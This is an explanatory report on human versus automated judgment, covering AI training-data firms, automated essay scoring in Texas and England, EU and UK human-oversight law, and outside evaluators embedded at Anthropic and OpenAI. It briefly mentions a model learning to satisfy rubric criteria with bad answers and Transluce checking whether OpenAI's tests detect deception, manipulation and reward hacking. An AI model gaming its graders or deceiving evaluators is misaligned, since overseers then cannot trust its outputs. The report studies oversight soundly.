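AI developers continue to spend heavily on human expertise. Mercor, which hires professionals to produce training data, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), which summarizes reporting by The Information. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors. Its main customers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose researchers produced the three studies of AI feedback and critics discussed above. Recruiters have advertised pay of $400 an hour for lawyers to train models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

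In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), argues that demand for expertise grows as models become more capable. He was announcing a $750 million funding round, so he had an obvious reason to think so. His customers' spending is better evidence, because they know more than anyone about how well AI feedback works and would save a great deal of money if it could fully replace the professionals they pay.

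But much of this money pays for work other than rating answers. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them") reports that AI companies have spent billions of dollars on professionals who write strict criteria for good work. It follows a writer it calls Katya, who had lost her content marketing job to ChatGPT. On her first Mercor project, she and hundreds of others wrote questions a user might ask, then ideal answers, then detailed lists of what made those answers ideal. She later got a second job assessing conversations between a chatbot and its users, so labs still buy ratings.

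A lab can spend more on people while people make a shrinking share of the judgments. If a lawyer who charges $400 an hour takes three hours to write a rubric, the rubric costs $1,200. If a model judge then applies it to 10,000 answers, the lawyer's work costs 12 cents per answer. The spending is strong evidence that training still needs human judgment, but much weaker evidence that it still needs a person to compare each pair of answers, the job that Anthropic and Google first handed to models.

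The spending also doesn't show that the experts' work is always good. 虎嗅网's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on the industry, describes labs that now calculate what they gain from the data they buy and blacklist suppliers of messy data. It also reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding test, and that a check found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems examined. Spending could also fall. Some researchers expect simulated software environments, in which a model learns by completing tasks, to replace part of the human feedback. Mercor predicts that foundation model companies will supply less than a third of its revenue by 2030, though mainly because it hopes to sell more to other customers.

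A person who writes a rubric also has much less chance to correct the model than one who rates its answers. Katya's managers never told her whose model she was training or what the project was for, and they cancelled the project within days of her starting. If that model later learned to meet her criteria with bad answers, she would have had no way to find out.

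## Automated scoring of essays and exams

Software was learning to imitate human markers decades before AI developers began hiring people to write rubrics. In *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, Les Perelman, a former director of writing at MIT and a persistent critic of automated scoring, dates the method to Project Essay Grade, a 1966 program. Exam boards also have unusually good data on human error, because they check their markers constantly and students can ask for a second opinion.

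### How scoring engines work

An older scoring engine predicts the mark a person would have given. Its developers typically build it in four steps:

1. People mark a few thousand answers to a question.
2. Software measures features of each answer, such as its length, vocabulary and spelling errors.
3. A statistical procedure finds the weights on those features that best reproduce the human marks.
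4. The engine applies the same weights to new answers.

A toy engine might use the formula

mark = 0.5 + 0.006 × words − 0.1 × spelling errors.

A 400-word essay with four spelling errors would get 2.5. If the student repeated a correctly spelled 100-word paragraph, the mark would rise to 3.1. Real engines use many more features and are designed to catch such tricks, but they don't understand the argument either.

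A language model can instead read an answer alongside the rubric and propose a mark, with or without training on answers that people have marked. Joanna Williamson, in *Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for the English exams regulator Ofqual, compares the main types:

| | Feature-based engine | Language model trained on marked answers | Language model given only instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
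| Experts can trace how it reached a mark | Yes | No | No |
| The same answer always gets the same mark | Yes | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| It may learn bias from the human marks | Yes | Yes | No |
| It may bring bias from other training text | No | Yes | Yes |

Developers usually validate all three by comparing the automated marks with human ones. Williamson cites earlier work that distinguishes predicting human marks from improving on them, and holds that agreement with human markers, by itself, supports only a claim to predict their marks. This is a problem for anyone who wants to replace human markers because they are unreliable, since that case depends on improving on human marks.

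An engine trained on human marks can still be more accurate than the markers, because learning from many of them can average out their random errors. Suppose two markers' scores have a correlation of 0.64. A perfect engine would have a correlation of 0.8 with either of them. An engine that reaches 0.70 agrees with the markers better than they agree with each other, and if its errors are unrelated to theirs, its correlation with the essays' true quality is 0.70 / 0.8, or about 0.88, compared with 0.8 for a marker. But if the markers overrate long essays and the engine has learned to do the same, some of the 0.70 comes from that shared mistake, and the engine could be less accurate than they are.

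### The 2012 competition

In 2012 the Hewlett Foundation paid for the best-known comparison of scoring engines and human graders. The study grew out of a contest called the Automated Student Assessment Prize, according to Education Week (2012), whose coverage Hewlett also helped fund. Two groups of states designing new school tests supported the work, and six of their member states supplied the essays. Cost was a large part of the appeal. Getting Smart's *Automated Essay Scoring Demonstrated Effective in Big Trial* explained that many states used only multiple-choice questions because written answers cost too much and took too long to grade.

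In one part of the project, about 140 contestants competed publicly for $100,000 in prizes. In the other, a private demonstration, nine developers ran their engines on a sample of 22,000 essays. The nine, as listed by Education Week, included Carnegie Mellon University and most of the big names in American testing, such as Pearson, CTB/McGraw-Hill and the Educational Testing Service (ETS). Mark Shermis, an education dean at the University of Akron, and the data scientist Ben Hamner wrote up the demonstration.

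The main measure of agreement was quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily:

weighted κ = 1 − (average squared difference between two sets of scores) / (average squared difference expected by chance).

Suppose two markers' scores have the same average and a standard deviation of 1 point. If the scores were unrelated, the squared difference between them would average 2. If the markers agree on 60% of essays and differ by one point on the rest, the squared difference averages 0.4, so weighted kappa is 0.8. Weighted kappa would also be 0.8 if they agreed on 90% of essays and differed by two points on the other 10%, though this would feel different to the students.

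Shermis and Hamner concluded that automated scoring could produce scores "similar to human scores". Getting Smart's *Better Tests, More Writing, Deeper Learning* (2012) quotes Shermis making the stronger claim that the engines "did as well or better than the human graders".

### Perelman's critique

Perelman (2024), in *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, argues that the data don't support this. The study never defined good writing, which the engines were supposed to measure, and half the samples were one-paragraph answers about a text. Another Perelman critique, *Automated essay scoring and NAPLAN*, adds that the answers in five of the eight sets averaged between 99 and 173 words. In the four sets where the engines did best, the states had marked only content, not the quality of the writing.

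Perelman's most damaging objection is that, for those four sets, the study used the higher of two human scores as the reference label, which gave machines and people different targets. Suppose each marker is equally likely to give an essay a 2 or a 3. Two markers will agree half the time. But an engine that always gives such essays a 3 will match the higher score 75% of the time, because that is how often at least one marker gives a 3. The engine appears to beat the markers by 25 percentage points, although it would match either marker alone only half the time.

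The objection that good writing is hard to define is weaker, since it applies to human marks too. States also set short-answer questions, so an engine that could mark only those would still be useful, even if one could object to calling the answers essays.

Perelman also cites an analysis by Randy Bennett and Mo Zhang of ETS as refuting the claim that the engines matched the reliability of human readers. ETS sells a scoring engine and took part in the demonstration, so if Perelman describes the analysis fairly, it is more persuasive than Perelman's own. Perelman isn't neutral either. According to the National Education Policy Center, a teachers' union invited Perelman to write the Australian critique, and the union's members had reason to welcome it. The Center also quotes a researcher whose study Perelman had attacked as replying, "I'll never read anything Les Perelman ever writes", which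 doesn't help establish who was right about the data.

The essays were the field's standard test for years afterward. Li and Ng (2024), in *Automated Essay Scoring*, complain that much recent work focuses on beating earlier models on one standard dataset, which isn't necessarily good for the field.

### Texas puts an engine in charge

Texas began using an automated engine to score written answers on its state tests, STAAR, in December 2023. A redesign of the tests had multiplied the number of written answers by six or seven. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the Texas Education Agency had hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 in 2024. The agency built the engine from 3,000 answers that people had scored in two rounds.

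The agency argued mainly that automated scoring would save money. It estimated that using only human scorers would require four to five times as many of them and cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year, according to News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). This argument required the agency to show that the engine scored about as well as people, not that people scored badly. *STAAR Writing ASE Misconceptions and Facts*, from ESC Region 13, one of the state's regional service centres, accordingly claims "comparable reliability" to human scorers.

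People still score at least a quarter of the written answers, including some on which the engine has little confidence. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* reports that the engine did badly on the low-confidence answers, which suggests that it was referring the right ones to people. The agency also says that every question met its standards on a random sample, and calls the scoring "accurate, reliable, and fair".

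School districts were less impressed, because many more students than before got zero for their essays. The agency gave other explanations, including that many students in the first round were retaking the test. A group of districts sued in 2024, partly over the automated scoring, and lost in July 2025. Andrew Ho, a Harvard professor who advises Texas on its tests, testified for the state that the evidence pointed to a real decline in achievement.

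### What rescoring found

Districts can ask for a person to rescore a test. The score can't fall, and the district pays $50 if it doesn't rise. In 2025, Dallas submitted 5,420 tests, and 35% received higher scores. At one high school, seven students went from failing English to passing after rescoring.

Menchaca (2026), in *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*, reported that requests then soared. Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026) summarizes the figures:

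| Spring | Requests | Scores raised |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 21,620 | Nearly 6,200 by July (about 28%) |
| 2026 | 64,489 | Over 13,300 (about 21%) |

These rates are weak evidence about the engine's accuracy. Suppose two careful scorers agree on 60% of essays and are otherwise equally likely to be higher or lower than each other. A second reading would then raise 20% of scores on randomly chosen essays, even if the first scorer had done nothing wrong. Districts submit the tests that look too low, rather than a random sample. The agency's defence that the raised scores are a tiny share of all tests is also weak evidence. In 2025 districts had submitted fewer than 1% of more than 3 million reading tests, and nobody knows how many of the other scores would have changed.

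The origin of the raised scores is more informative. In 2026 the engine had given 58% of them and people had given 42%. If people score about a quarter of answers, their scores were raised roughly twice as often, relative to the number they gave, as the engine's:

(0.42 / 0.25) / (0.58 / 0.75) ≈ 2.2.

This makes it hard to blame the engine for most of the instability. It doesn't show that human scorers are worse than the engine, because they are assigned many of the difficult answers and districts may have disputed a larger share of their scores.

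Third grade, where pupils are eight or nine years old, is the exception. Dallas submitted about 450 of these tests for rescoring in 2025, and 85% came back higher. Nearly 40% gained at least four points on a ten-point scale. Statewide, about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts submitted went up. Random variation in scoring can't raise more than half of a random selection, and four points is a lot even for a selection of suspicious cases. The original scoring was probably too harsh, although the rubric or the rescorers could account for part of the gap. The problem may have continued in 2026. *TEA releases STAAR results for grades 3-8* (Cave, 2026), written for an association of Texas educators, found that about half of third graders got zero on that year's essay and none got a 9 or 10.

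Chief Justice Scott Brister, who wrote the 2025 ruling, was not persuaded by the rescoring figures. He reasoned that rescoring shows whether the engine and a person agreed, but not which one was right. That is true of a single essay, but a large gap in one direction still needs explaining. The agency could test for bias by having people rescore a random sample of essays without seeing the first score. It could let scores fall as well as rise and publish the results for each grade.

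Some errors in Texas did not involve the engine. In September 2026 the agency gave extra credit to about 27,200 students for answers consisting of a number, word or phrase, according to Texas Public Radio's *After rescoring STAAR exams, 11 Texas districts seeing A-F grades improve* (2026). The engine had not scored these answers. Experts had decided to accept some answers that the original rules rejected, and the agency gave the example of "ferst" for "first". That review helped about twice as many students as all the year's rescoring requests.

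Texas has brought back some human scoring. Since December 2025, the state's education agency has automatically sent essays for hand-rescoring when a student is within one point of the next performance level (Texas Education Agency, 2026). A 2025 law makes this kind of rescoring compulsory from the 2027–28 school year, when new tests replace STAAR. Schools must then get results within two business days of the end of testing, but students will take the writing section in April, a month before the rest (Texas Education Agency, *Overview of House Bill 8*, 2025). That should leave time for some hand-scoring. The new tests will use the same mix of engine and human scoring, according to the Washington Examiner's *Texas legislature replaces STAAR Test with three new tests*.

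The dispute has also created a market. In November 2026 CoGrader, which sells an AI grader to teachers, announced that its scores were within one point of the official Texas score on 98.3% of 1,764 answers, according to EdTech Chronicle's *CoGrader’s Texas STAAR AI Grader Scores Essays Within One Point* (2026). How impressive this is depends on the scale, because on a question worth 0 to 2 points, a program that gave every answer a 1 would always be within one point. The state's engine scores about three-quarters of written answers, so some of the official scores may also have been produced by software.

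### How Ofqual reports human error

Ofqual regulates England's main school exams, GCSEs and A levels, and does not sell marking. Its report *Marking consistency metrics*, by Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira, used data from the exam boards' own checks in summer 2017. The boards mostly check examiners by "seeding", in which senior examiners choose some answers and agree a "definitive" mark for each. The boards then mix these answers, unidentified, into examiners' ordinary work, typically as about 5% of it. An examiner whose marks are too far off may need retraining or have to stop marking. Seeding produced about 16.2 million comparisons, and double marking another 198,000.

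Rhead and colleagues combined these to calculate the chance that a student gets the grade the senior examiners would have given. It ranged from 96% for a mathematics qualification to 52% for one in English language and literature. The chance of being within one grade was above 95% for every qualification.

A company selling AI marking could quote the 52% without explaining it. Newspapers did something similar with an earlier Ofqual study, which led to the headline *Half of English literature exam papers not given correct grade*. Ofqual calls the senior examiners' grade "definitive" but accepts that other grades can be legitimate too. Its *11 things we know about marking and 2 things we don't …yet* (2019) explains that if some examiners give an essay 7 and others 8, it would be hard to call the 8 an error. Counting every legitimate mark as right would raise the figures, but the exam boards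 record only one.

Rhead and colleagues also give reasons why the figures might be too high. Examiners might remember the mark for a seed they have marked before, and a board could improve its results by choosing answers that are easy to mark as seeds. They warn that using the figures to set targets could therefore damage the checks that produce them. Few of the companies discussed earlier explained both why their own figures might be too high and why they might be too low.

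Ofqual's interest is the opposite of a vendor's, because it is responsible for the exam system and grades are worth less if nobody trusts them. In a 2025 answer to a parliamentary question, Ofqual described marking as "generally good". It has nevertheless published figures that critics of the system can use, and these are easier to believe because they go against Ofqual's interest.

### Why AI can't be the only marker in England

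Ofqual (2024) ruled out AI as the sole marker of students' work, partly because its rules define an assessor as "a person", as Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* explains. Using a machine as the sole marker would therefore break the rule even if it marked better than every human examiner.

Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) says AI is "nowhere near ready to take over high stakes marking", but is promising for training markers and checking their work. Ofqual worries about bias and appeals, because a student who challenges a mark is owed a reason, and a language model's explanation may not describe how it reached the mark. Ofqual updated its policy in July 2026, but its regulatory approach "remains the same", according to BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*. Dyson's *More ‘scrutiny’ of coursework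 plans to protect exams from AI* (2026) reports that Ofqual's head, Ian Bauckham, said that summer that AI was "not actually as good as you might think" at marking, though it was already cutting costs and increasing accuracy elsewhere in the exam system.

The assessment industry would like more freedom to use AI marking. RM's *The implications of Ofqual’s AI policy update for digital assessment* says some countries want to adopt AI marking faster than Ofqual's rules seem to allow. RM runs a marking platform and is adding AI marking to it. *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, from the e-Assessment Association, whose members include technology providers, argues directly from human error, citing markers' "fatigue, inconsistency and marker drift". It also describes one project in which AI agreed with moderated marks on more than 91% of answers and referred doubtful ones to people. The association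 doesn't say whether the answers were long essays, for which that rate would be remarkable, or single words, for which it might be poor.

Williamson discusses a subtler version of the argument, made by some philosophers, that it is unfair to demand that AI explain its decisions when people can't fully explain theirs. Jocelyn Maclure replies that this compares a machine with a lone person, whereas important human decisions come from institutions designed to limit individual failings. Maclure's example is the courts, and Williamson sees a parallel in exams, where training, seeding and reviews exist because examiners make mistakes. This is a good reason to compare AI with the whole marking process, but it doesn't show that the human process is better, since an exam board could apply many of the same checks to a model.

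### Language models as markers

The studies that Williamson reviews have mixed results. Owen Henkel and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4 graded short answers as well as expert human raters, with no special training and little work on its instructions. They suggested using it for low-stakes grading. Tamara Tate and colleagues advised against using AI for high-stakes marks.

Several models marked inconsistently. Tate and colleagues found that reducing the randomness in a model's output, which should make its marks more stable, sometimes made them less stable, for reasons they couldn't identify. Companies also update their models without notice. This might not matter much to a school, but an exam board has to mark this year's students to the same standard as last year's. Newer methods can be easier to fool than older ones. Susan Lottridge and colleagues found that engines built on BERT, an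 early language model, were more likely than a classical engine to overrate shuffled words and off-topic essays.

The most worrying result is that the gap between GPT-4o's marks and human marks differed between ethnic groups. Matthew Johnson and Mo Zhang found this when they had the model score essays without any examples of marked work. They also concluded that it was better at predicting the writer's ethnicity than the essay's score. Whatever the model used to guess ethnicity seemed to be connected with the unfairness in its marks, but the researchers couldn't identify it. Human markers may be biased too, so the gap alone doesn't show how much of the unfairness came from the model.

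Some of this evidence comes from an interested party, ETS, which makes the e-rater scoring software. Johnson and Zhang worked there, as did Jodi Casabianca and colleagues, who found the evidence for GPT-4's scores too weak to justify using them in an exam without human ratings or e-rater scores.

All these models are several generations old, so their accuracy is a poor guide to what the best models of late 2026 could do. The concern about ethnicity is harder to dismiss without a new test, because a more capable model may mark better but may also be better at picking up clues about who wrote the essay.

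### Other ways to reduce marking error

An exam board has several ways to reduce errors, and a simple model gives a rough estimate of what each can achieve. Suppose a grade covers 10 marks and one examiner's marks have a standard deviation of 5 around the definitive mark. If students are spread evenly across the grade, their average chance of getting the definitive grade is about 61%, close to Ofqual's figures for history and English.

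| Arrangement | Scatter (marks) | Chance of the definitive grade |
|---|---|---|
| One examiner | 5.0 | 61% |
| One examiner, better mark scheme | 4.0 | 68% |
| Average of two examiners | 3.5 | 72% |
| Average of four examiners | 2.5 | 80% |

Double marking gains 11 percentage points here, but England's exam boards have around 15 million scripts to mark in three months, and adding a second examiner for each would roughly double the work. A mark scheme that reduced the scatter by 30% would help as much as a second examiner and cost far less, if one could be written. In 2019 Ofqual was planning a study of how consistent essay marking could become with the best available training and monitoring. AI marking should have to beat that level of consistency, which comparisons with ordinary markers leave out.

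In comparative judgment, examiners say which of two essays is better instead of marking each one. A statistical model turns many such choices into a scale, much as a reward model turns raters' choices into scores. A strict examiner and a lenient one can then agree, because neither has to decide which essays deserve a 7. But the method takes many comparisons, 5,000 if each of 1,000 essays has to appear in ten. A student who appeals can also be told little more than that their essay lost more comparisons than someone else's. And if every examiner prefers longer essays, longer essays will get higher scores.

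Boards could also set more multiple-choice questions, on which markers hardly disagree, but those may not test well whether a student can build an argument. Or they could report a mark with its uncertainty, such as "173 [+/- 4]", instead of a grade. When Ofqual consulted on the idea around 2013, 84% of respondents wanted to keep grades. Texas could report the uncertainty in its school ratings in a similar way. Michelle Rinehart, a superintendent there, complained that the ratings don't account for error in the scores. In 2026, a single point moved one district from a C to a B.

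Automation looks best in this comparison as the second marker. If a model's marks scatter about as much as an examiner's and its errors are independent of the examiner's, averaging their marks gives the same 72% as adding a second examiner, for very little money. In one design Williamson describes, the model and the examiner mark separately, and scripts on which they disagree widely go to another person. The examiner can't see the model's mark, so can't simply defer to it. If people only check a model's marks, most of which are right, they may stop doing the thinking that marking requires.

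Making the model the main marker would save much more, but exam boards might gradually lose the people who can tell when it is wrong. Most of England's examiners are teachers, who usually start marking to learn how assessment works so they can prepare their own students better. Williamson warns that fewer would gain that experience if machines took over the marking. An engine trained on one year's marks also keeps applying that year's standards, even when teachers' idea of a good answer has changed.

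## Legal duties to keep a human decision maker, and outside assessors of AI

Ofqual's rule that an exam assessor must be a person is unusually strict. Most laws that protect a role for people let a machine do much of the work, so a firm can often replace its reviewers with a model and still comply.

### What EU and UK law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, these people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

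Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each decision. It would allow an exam board in an EU country to let a model mark every script, provided that staff could monitor and overrule it. The law is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a watch list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities.

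These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems used in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The National Law Review reports that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, took effect six days before that date and moved the start to 2 December 2027. For AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

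Automation bias is the only cognitive bias that the Act mentions. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that the clause will achieve much, because it places the duty on the developer while many of the causes lie elsewhere. The developer of a hiring tool can warn recruiters not to rely on it too much, but the employer decides whether they get ten minutes or thirty seconds for each applicant. Awareness may not help much either, because a recruiter who knows about automation bias may still have no time to read the application.

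The EU's Digital Services Act protects people at a later stage, when a user complains. Users of an online platform have at least six months to challenge a decision to remove their post, stop them earning money from it or suspend their account. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up. Under Article 20(6), the platform must decide these complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means", according to the text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*.

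The article does not cover the first decision, so Meta can let a model remove a post without a person seeing it. The supervision it requires may not mean that somebody reads every complaint. It also helps only if people complain. If a model wrongly removes 1,000 posts and 50 of the people who posted them object, the staff can find at most 50 of the mistakes.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, comes closest to a right to a human decision. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing with legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can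 contest the decision.

The ban covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it doesn't apply to a bank whose staff consider a model's recommendation and then decide for themselves. Adding a human signature doesn't necessarily exempt a bank, however. The EU's Court of Justice held in its 2023 SCHUFA ruling that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on the score. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* noted in the summer of 2026 that negotiations were still under way.

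The UK has already loosened its own version of the rule. Since 5 February 2026, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has let organisations make most significant decisions by machine alone if they tell people about the decisions and let them make their case, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The main remaining restriction concerns sensitive data, such as health records. Emma Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

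Under the new UK law, a decision is solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement". Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful, so they could in principle accept a fairly cursory check. The standard is lower still for the intelligence services. The rules on automation don't apply to a decision if the process gives a person an "opportunity" to accept, reject or influence it, so having an analyst who approves everything unread would seem to be enough.

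| | Requires | Still allows |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027) | High-risk systems that people can understand, override and stop | Decisions that nobody approves individually |
| Digital Services Act, Article 20(6) | Qualified staff to supervise decisions on complaints | Fully automated removal of posts |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A real human part in significant decisions, with three exceptions | Automated advice, and automated decisions with minor effects |
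| UK law since February 2026 | Four safeguards, including human intervention on request | Most significant decisions by machine alone |

None of these rules seems likely to prevent Anthropic from having a classifier, instead of a programmer, approve a coding agent's commands. A coding agent isn't ordinarily a high-risk system, and permission to run a command is rarely a decision about a person. The rules also mostly don't cover model judges that compare chatbot answers.

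### Ben Green's critique

Laws like these assume that people can oversee algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and argued that this assumption is usually wrong. People defer to algorithms when they shouldn't and override good advice. Telling them to use their discretion doesn't help them distinguish good advice from bad.

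Green also argues that a check that doesn't work can be worse than none, because it makes a flawed system easier to adopt. Suppose a city wants to use software that wrongly flags many families for welfare fraud. Without a human check, officials would have to defend the software's error rate. If a caseworker must approve every flag, officials can answer that a person always decides, even if the caseworker approves nearly all of them. In 2016, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider risk scores from a program called COMPAS at sentencing, partly because the judges were free to disagree with the scores.

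Green argues that vendors can sell an algorithm as more accurate than people and then, when it fails, point out that a person made the final decision. The law makes this inconsistency tempting for firms that cite human error, because their marketing benefits if human reviewers look careless, while their lawyers may need to show that the same reviewers' involvement is "meaningful".

Some employers already appear to claim more human control than they have. Inside Privacy reports that the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), found that many employers described their recruitment software as only supporting decisions, when there was often no meaningful human involvement. The ICO (2026) also cites inconsistent practice on human involvement in its impact assessment for new guidance. It consulted on the guidance until 29 May 2026.

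It is not established whether firms have cited human error to get these laws weakened. A legal commentary from Chambers says businesses have lobbied on automated decisions for some time, often without realising that the old UK rules already permitted many of them. It doesn't describe their arguments, which may have been about cost or red tape instead. Clearer examples in other areas include the driverless-car groups that cited human error to Congress and the e-Assessment Association, which complained about tired markers in its response to Ofqual.

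Green draws on much the same evidence as the sellers of model judges but reaches a very different conclusion. Both arguments are weakened by relying on how people perform under existing arrangements. Green's critique also dates from 2021 and concerns government algorithms, many of them simple risk scores, so it can't establish how people perform alongside the models of 2026.

### When adding a person helps

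A second check sounds as if it could only improve matters, but a reviewer who can overrule a model can also overrule it when it is right. Suppose the model gives the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question in a share e of cases. The reviewer overturns a share b of its wrong answers and a share a of its right ones. The reviewer raises accuracy only if

e × b > (1 − e) × a.

If the model is wrong 10% of the time, a reviewer who corrects half of its errors must overturn fewer than 5.6% of its right answers to reduce the total number of errors. If the model is wrong 1% of the time, the limit falls to about 0.5%. A reviewer who is as careful as before could therefore start adding more errors than they correct once the model improves.

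Experiments fit this fairly well. Green found that people given an algorithm's advice generally did better than people without it, but worse than the algorithm alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding people lowered performance when the AI was better. Combinations also did worse on tasks that involved making decisions than on tasks that involved creating something, which is discouraging for oversight because it consists mostly of making decisions.

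The average doesn't distinguish between different ways of combining the model and the person. If either can block an item, adding the person can't increase misses, though it can increase false alarms. If both have to flag an item, as in the two-step filter that Levi and colleagues suggested for videos, adding the person can increase misses but not false alarms. An organisation that fears one kind of error much more than the other may want a second check even if it lowers overall accuracy.

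### Four conclusions from the same failure

Suppose an agency discovers that its caseworkers approve 86% of an algorithm's clearly wrong recommendations. A vendor would probably propose that a second model review the recommendations instead. The finding fits equally well with giving the caseworkers a different job, using the algorithm for less, or making someone above them responsible for whether it works.

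The case for automating the check is strongest where someone has tested a model and the people it would replace on the same items, and the people did much worse. Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers comes closest to this. The pooled experiments suggest that where the model is much better, having a person approve each answer may make the results worse as well as adding cost. But those experiments don't show whether people would do better under another arrangement, or what happens once nobody is practised enough to correct the model.

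Redesigning the human role makes more sense if people fail because of the conditions of the job. FedScoop points out that a reviewer can satisfy a legal requirement while lacking the information, expertise, time or institutional support to challenge the system. An agency could give each caseworker a tenth as many cases and let them record their own view before they see the algorithm's output. Or it could have them set limits at the start instead of approving each step, as the coding tests by Yang and colleagues suggest. But a redesign can fail too. Until someone tests it, no one knows whether the oversight is "meaningful", and an agency could spend years adjusting a check that never works.

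Restricting the system is the better option when neither people nor models can catch its worst errors. If a welfare algorithm wrongly stops payments and nobody can reliably tell which cases are wrong, the agency could use it only to find people who are owed money, where a mistake does less harm. Simon Willison prefers isolating coding agents for the same reason. However, the agency would lose whatever the system did well, and if caseworkers made more mistakes without the algorithm, the restriction would leave claimants worse off.

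Green prefers to move the burden to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes would work. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval. Before adopting a system, the people who choose it would therefore have to consider whether caseworkers can catch its errors. This approach also places responsibility on officials who, unlike caseworkers, have the power to change the caseload or cancel the contract.

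The main difficulty is that institutions are also made up of people. A review board can be hurried or captured by the vendor, and it may approve whatever the agency submits, much as a programmer who has already approved dozens of prompts approves the next one. Green's proposal is also meant for governments, and private platforms have no equivalent of democratic approval before they change how they moderate content.

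The agency can't choose between these options from the 86% figure alone. It would need to know how often the second model errs on the same cases, how caseworkers do with more time, and how many mistakes people made before the algorithm arrived. A vendor has a reason to measure only the first. Johannes Walter, an economics researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, complains that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea". People could easily come to treat a model judge the same way.

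### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

If a developer automates its own checks, people outside the company may be the most likely to notice when those checks fail. Until recently, they mostly saw finished models. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to "embedded" evaluators, who would work inside it with access similar to that of employees.

On 15 October Anthropic said it had begun giving such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish some safety information because it is commercially sensitive or useful to attackers, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and report their conclusions. The six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams.

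Anthropic chose METR, but METR controls most of what it publishes. According to the Ukrainian report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), which quotes the terms, Anthropic can't veto a publication. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

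OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee level" access. On 16 November the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman had promised.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has published the terms of its assessment of OpenAI in unusual detail in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It will examine whether OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

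| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves the individual staff |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk teams | A handful of models and selected tests, for six weeks |
| What the company can have removed | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the assessor can say about removals | Whether they were justified | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

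Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. If it found a serious problem in such a model, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full findings, but it couldn't tell the public. This is a large gap because a company's unreleased models may be its most capable. In other respects, the terms are better than they might have been. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, keeps editorial control, and will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

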